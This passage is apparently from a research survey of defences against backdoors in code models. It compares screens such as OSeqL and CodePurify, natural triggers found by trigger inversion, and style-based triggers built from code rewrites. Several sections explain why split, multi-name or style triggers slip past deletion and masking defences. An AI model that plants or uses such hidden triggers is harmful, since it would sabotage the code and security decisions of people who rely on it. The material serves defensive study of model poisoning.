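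FreqRank and ConfGuard also rely on the payload being the same text every time. If a backdoor made the model choose insecure settings that varied to fit the surrounding code, FreqRank would have no repeated string to find, and the output might not contain the long run of high-confidence tokens that ConfGuard detects. SCD compares predictions with and without the non-functional text, so the payload can take any form as long as the extractor removes the trigger.

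An operator could also combine methods, though neither group tried this. For example, running ConfGuard on every request and FreqRank only after an alarm would limit the slow step to a few requests and give the developer a reason to read the list.

### OSeqL and CodePurify on large code models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of OSeqL or CodePurify on a current large code model. The SCD paper compared its method with ONION and two ways of rewriting the request. Borana and colleagues compared FreqRank with sorting by length and with RAP, an older defence for text classifiers that they had to adapt. Wang and colleagues used ONION, a perplexity check and CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens with those of a clean second model. Nobody has compared SCD, FreqRank and ConfGuard with each other either.

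The closest 2026 evidence is Chen and colleagues' study of natural backdoors, which includes the larger models StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, but they ran CodePurify only on the small ones, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. On code repair, it lowered the success rate of natural triggers from 5.9% to 2.8% for CodeBERT, from 3.1% to 1.6% for CodeT5 and from 2.3% to 2.0% for UniXcoder. The share of exactly correct repairs fell by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. On describing code in words, CodePurify lowered the triggers' success rate from 16.0% to 8.4% for CodeT5 but raised it from 3.0% to 3.6% for UniXcoder. These triggers were weak even without CodePurify, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work against a planted backdoor that succeeds 90% of the time.

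A direct test would take little new work. The SCD team has published its trained models and datasets, so a researcher could run CodePurify on them without planting a new backdoor. The researcher would mainly need to mask words and phrases in the English specification instead of identifiers and statements, and score only the part of the answer whose probability changes most.

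## Triggers that deletion and masking miss

OSeqL and CodePurify both assume that one removable piece of code carries the trigger's whole effect. OSeqL reports at most one line, and CodePurify replaces only the element with the highest suspicion score. Both methods therefore need the model's confidence to change a lot when that piece is removed and little when any other piece is removed.

### How the signal disappears

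Suppose a function has six elements, each on its own line, and a backdoored model assigns the answer "safe" a probability of 0.99. The table shows hypothetical probabilities of "safe" after a screen masks one element, for four kinds of trigger.

| Masked element | Trigger in one element | Two elements, both needed | Two elements, either enough | A style used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
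| 2 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All trigger elements together | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

When the trigger is in one element, the answer flips once and the concentration *C* of the suspicion scores is 0.80. When the trigger requires two elements together, both have high suspicion scores and *C* falls to 0.53. Replacing either one still disables the trigger, so a trigger with several parts isn't always a problem.

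The signal disappears when either element alone can activate the backdoor. Masking one leaves the other in place, so no answer flips and the largest score is 0.02. *C* is 0.03, about the same as for the invented clean snippets in the section on entropy. Even if CodePurify raised an alarm, it would replace only one element, and the other would still activate the backdoor.

A style trigger has the same effect. Masking one element removes only a little of the pattern, so the scores are small and even (*C* is 0.01). Mu and colleagues take even scores to mean that the code is clean.

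Masking elements in pairs would expose the third kind of trigger, but a function with 60 elements has 1,770 pairs, which would take about 18 seconds to test at 0.01 seconds per call. Masking every group of three would take nearly six minutes. Removing several working statements at once would also change the model's answer on more clean functions, causing more false alarms.

### Why OSeqL cannot find a renamed identifier

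A renamed variable usually appears on several lines, so deleting one line leaves the name on the others, as with the third kind of trigger in the table.

In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, attacks that used a renamed identifier as the trigger still succeeded about 89% to 99% of the time after OSeqL had run. Clean models give the attacker's answer much less often, so ordinary mistakes can't explain rates that high.

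Sometimes a trigger name appears on only one line, as a function's own name often does. Deleting the signature removes the trigger, but it also removes the parameters and leaves code that no longer parses. OSeqL might report the right line, but a reviewer would probably dismiss the alarm, because reviewers usually check whether the line is dead code, and this one is a working signature.

CodePurify avoids these problems by masking every occurrence of a name at once, but it masks only one name at a time. If an attacker marked several names in the same way, masking one would leave the rest.

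### Triggers that no attacker planted

Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors, which arise without any poisoning, in normally trained models. They used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a chosen answer to an input pattern that produces it. For this they used the search part of EliBadCode, which many of the same researchers had built to reconstruct planted triggers.

The tool starts by replacing a variable or method name in a set of clean snippets with a random string of tokens. It then repeatedly uses the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens that push more of the snippets towards the chosen answer. It considers only tokens that could legally form a name, and it places them where the model is otherwise insensitive to changes. The result is one name made of several words.

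For defect detection, the target answers were "safe" and "vulnerable". For code summarization, the attacks were meant to replace a word such as "open" with its opposite, and for code repair, to replace a symbol such as `==` with `!=`. For code search, they were meant to rank a snippet higher whenever the query contained a particular word.

The next table shows how well the triggers worked before and after two defences, averaged over the chosen answers for each task. The code search rows give the snippet's average position as a percentage of the list, where a higher number means a weaker attack. All other rows give the attack success rate in percent.

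| Task and model | No defence | CodePurify | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 37.7 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Defect detection, UniXcoder | 68.1 | 29.1 | 1.2 |
| Code search, CodeBERT (position) | 27.2 | 37.1 | 49.3 |
| Code search, CodeT5 (position) | 28.1 | 33.0 | 46.9 |
| Code search, UniXcoder (position) | 26.5 | 38.2 | 49.9 |
| Code summarisation, CodeBERT | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
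| Code summarisation, CodeT5 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Code summarisation, UniXcoder | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Code repair, CodeBERT | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Code repair, CodeT5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Code repair, UniXcoder | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that only unlearning, which fine-tunes the model to break the link between a trigger and its answer, worked consistently. This slightly understates how well CodePurify did, since it lowered the attack success rate in 11 of the 12 rows. The other three defences, which clean the training data or change the training, each raised the attack success rate in at least three rows. CodePurify's main weakness is the attack success that remained, especially the 29.1% for UniXcoder on defect detection. It also lowered that model's clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

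The comparison is probably biased towards unlearning, because Chen and colleagues tested every defence against triggers from their own search, and the unlearning samples came from the same kind of search. They acknowledge that an attacker who finds a trigger the search missed could use it on the repaired model with almost the original success rate. Their improved search tool, ScanNBT, found a more varied set of triggers, so the original search had missed some.

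CodePurify is only partly successful on these triggers, even though each is a single name and CodePurify masks the whole name. This is probably because a natural trigger influences the model less, so the rest of the function still affects the answer and its elements also get noticeable scores. Chen and colleagues measured how far a trigger moves CodeBERT's internal representation of a snippet. In the last layer, the average distance was 7.82 for planted triggers and 2.82 for natural ones, and snippets with natural triggers stayed mixed in with clean ones.

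They also examined some of the names word by word. Each of these names from code search and code summarisation contained at least one word that occurs unusually often with the chosen answer in the training data. Removing that word from one code search trigger moved the snippet's average position from 31% to 41%, while removing other words generally made little difference. But the five most biased words, used on their own as triggers, did only slightly better than random words. The words in a name evidently work together, which is a reason to mask whole names instead of single tokens.

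Some of these triggers are more natural than others. In one defect detection example, the CodeBERT trigger is a string of five words, one of which never appears in the Devign dataset, so a programmer is unlikely to type it by accident. In a code search example, renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded secret from sixth place to second. The word `filename` appears in 3.66% of the Python samples in the code search dataset.

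An attacker may not need access to the model either. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's descriptions of code, searched the small model for triggers, and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One worked on 12% of inputs and the other two failed.

The search covers only names. Chen and colleagues suggest that indentation or the form of a loop could also act as a natural trigger, but current inversion methods cannot reliably search for them.

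### Triggers made by rewriting code

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, planted stylistic triggers of this kind. Throughout the function, their attack replaces common ways of writing something, such as a loop or an increment, with rarer code that does the same thing, and it adds no dead code.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered inputs to CodeBERT on all four tasks in the main experiment. With 1% poisoned, its success rate on defect detection fell to 70.5%, compared with 99.8% for dead-code triggers.

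Ye and colleagues then ran the defences activation clustering, spectral signatures, BadActs and DAN. BadActs pulls unusual internal activations back into the range of clean ones, and DAN measures how far a sample's internal features lie from those of clean samples. Each cell below gives the share of triggered samples caught, then the false alarm rate, both at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Defence | CodeT5, rewritten code | CodeT5, dead code | StarCoder, rewritten code | StarCoder, dead code |
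|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.1% / 23.2% | 40.0% / 26.3% | 48.4% / 26.5% | 100% / 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 19.5% / 4.1% | 43.6% / 4.4% | 30.3% / 3.3% | 23.2% / 3.6% |
| BadActs | 16.9% / 3.9% | 51.6% / 4.7% | 2.4% / 4.7% | 62.4% / 4.8% |
| DAN | 21.1% / 3.7% | 73.2% / 4.4% | 3.5% / 4.6% | 62.4% / 4.7% |
| Average | 18.4% / 8.7% | 52.1% / 10.0% | 21.1% / 9.8% | 62.0% / 3.3% |

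Rewritten code was harder to detect in seven of the eight comparisons, the exception being spectral signatures on StarCoder. In three cases, the defence flagged a smaller share of triggered samples than of clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

This study did not evaluate the defences OSeqL or CodePurify. The way they work suggests they would do badly on rewritten code, but nobody appears to have tested this.

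There is a fairly strong case that OSeqL handles rewritten code poorly. If a function contains several rewritten constructs, deleting one line leaves the others in place. If it contains only one, OSeqL may report the right line, but the function needs that line, so the reviewer has no dead code to find. In a detection exercise by Ye and colleagues, two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds spotted 92% and 100% of the samples with dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with rewritten code.

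Another problem is that CodePurify keeps reserved keywords when it masks a statement. If the unusual feature is the choice of keyword, as when one kind of loop replaces another, the masked copy still contains part of the trigger. CodeBERT then fills the gaps around the same keyword, so the repaired code keeps the unusual form too. CodePurify might well catch the trigger in a short function with a single rewritten statement if the unusual feature is not a keyword, because masking that statement would remove the whole trigger.

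The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which Ye and colleagues trained CodeBERT defect detectors on nine triggers, each combining two rewrites, and then gave each model inputs with only one of the two. With only the more effective rewrite, the average attack success rate was within about four percentage points of the full trigger's in eight of the nine cases and about 15 points lower in the ninth. With only the less effective one, the attack still worked on 27 to 53% of inputs. A screen that always removed the more effective rewrite would therefore stop a good share of these attacks but leave many working.

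### Rewriting every input in a common style

Ye and colleagues found that normalising code style before training weakened a style trigger only when the rule converted the construct used as the trigger to a different form. Their trigger was a rare form of `for` loop, with a poisoning rate of 5%. Converting `for` loops to a different form cut the attack success rate from 89.1% to 7.2%. Normalising a different kind of construct left it at 89.0%, and converting `for` loops to the trigger's own form raised it to 99.2%.

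The defender needs a rule for every construct an attacker might have used. Each rule should always rewrite the construct into its most common form, since an attacker needs a rare one. A rule that rewrote incoming code into the trigger's form would activate the backdoor on clean functions too.

A language model can rewrite code without such a list of rules. Ye and colleagues asked ten models to put triggered code into a standard style, using 100 samples for each attack. The models disrupted 78 to 100% of the older triggers (dead code and altered names), but only 48 to 77% of the rewritten ones. The paper calls a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 the most effective model, but it had the lowest result on the rewritten triggers, at 48%, while Llama 3 had the highest, at 77%. This defence can run on each input as it arrives, but it carries the same risks as other kinds of normalisation.

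### Looking inside the model

A defender who has the model's weights can measure each token's influence without removing any tokens. Attention weights show how much the model uses each token when processing the others. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a token's internal representation changed slightly, and one backward pass computes them for every token.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) combines the two into an anomaly score for each token at inference time. It reports that in backdoored text models the trigger token dominates both signals and overrides the words around it. The defence lowered attack success rates significantly more than earlier methods did, across several kinds of attack.

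Those tests used text classifiers, and nobody appears to have repeated them on code. The method also depends on a dominant token, an assumption it largely shares with OSeqL and CodePurify. A trigger based on coding style would probably spread its influence over many tokens here too. One possible advantage is that the defender could add up the scores of related tokens, such as all the loop keywords in a function, with almost no extra computation.

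CodeDetector, an earlier defence for code models, cleans training data. It trains a model on the suspect data and finds the most important tokens with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. It then measures how much each of these tokens lowers the model's performance, and treats a token as a trigger if the drop exceeds 0.3. CodeDetector can't screen inputs to someone else's model because it needs both the training data and the weights of a model trained on it.

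It also fails on triggers made of many tokens. In *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) poisoned a CodeBERT clone detector with a grammatical dead-code trigger. The model's F1 score fell from 98.2% on clean code to 0 with the complete trigger inserted. Inserting the trigger's tokens one at a time lowered the score by at most about one percentage point, far below the threshold of 30. The other thresholds they tried did not help much.

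This is stronger evidence against testing tokens by insertion than against using gradients. The model had learned to respond to the tokens together, so no single one could activate the backdoor. Removing a whole statement works well on such a trigger, as CodePurify's results on dead code show. Insertion works better when a trigger has two parts and either one can activate the backdoor, because removing only one part changes almost nothing.

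A screen could combine masking with insertion. After masking, it would take the five highest-scoring elements, even if none stood out, insert each into 20 clean functions that the model classifies as vulnerable, and count how many answers changed to "safe". This would add 100 model calls per input and would not need access to the model's weights. It would miss triggers that are coding styles, because a style is not a piece of code that can be inserted. It might also wrongly flag an element such as a bounds check, which can change answers for legitimate reasons. Nobody seems to have tried this on code.

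A defender who has the model's weights can also remove the backdoor from the model itself. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, this cut the average success rate of one name-based attack on defect detection from 99.76% to 2.64%. However, the method searches only for triggers made of names.
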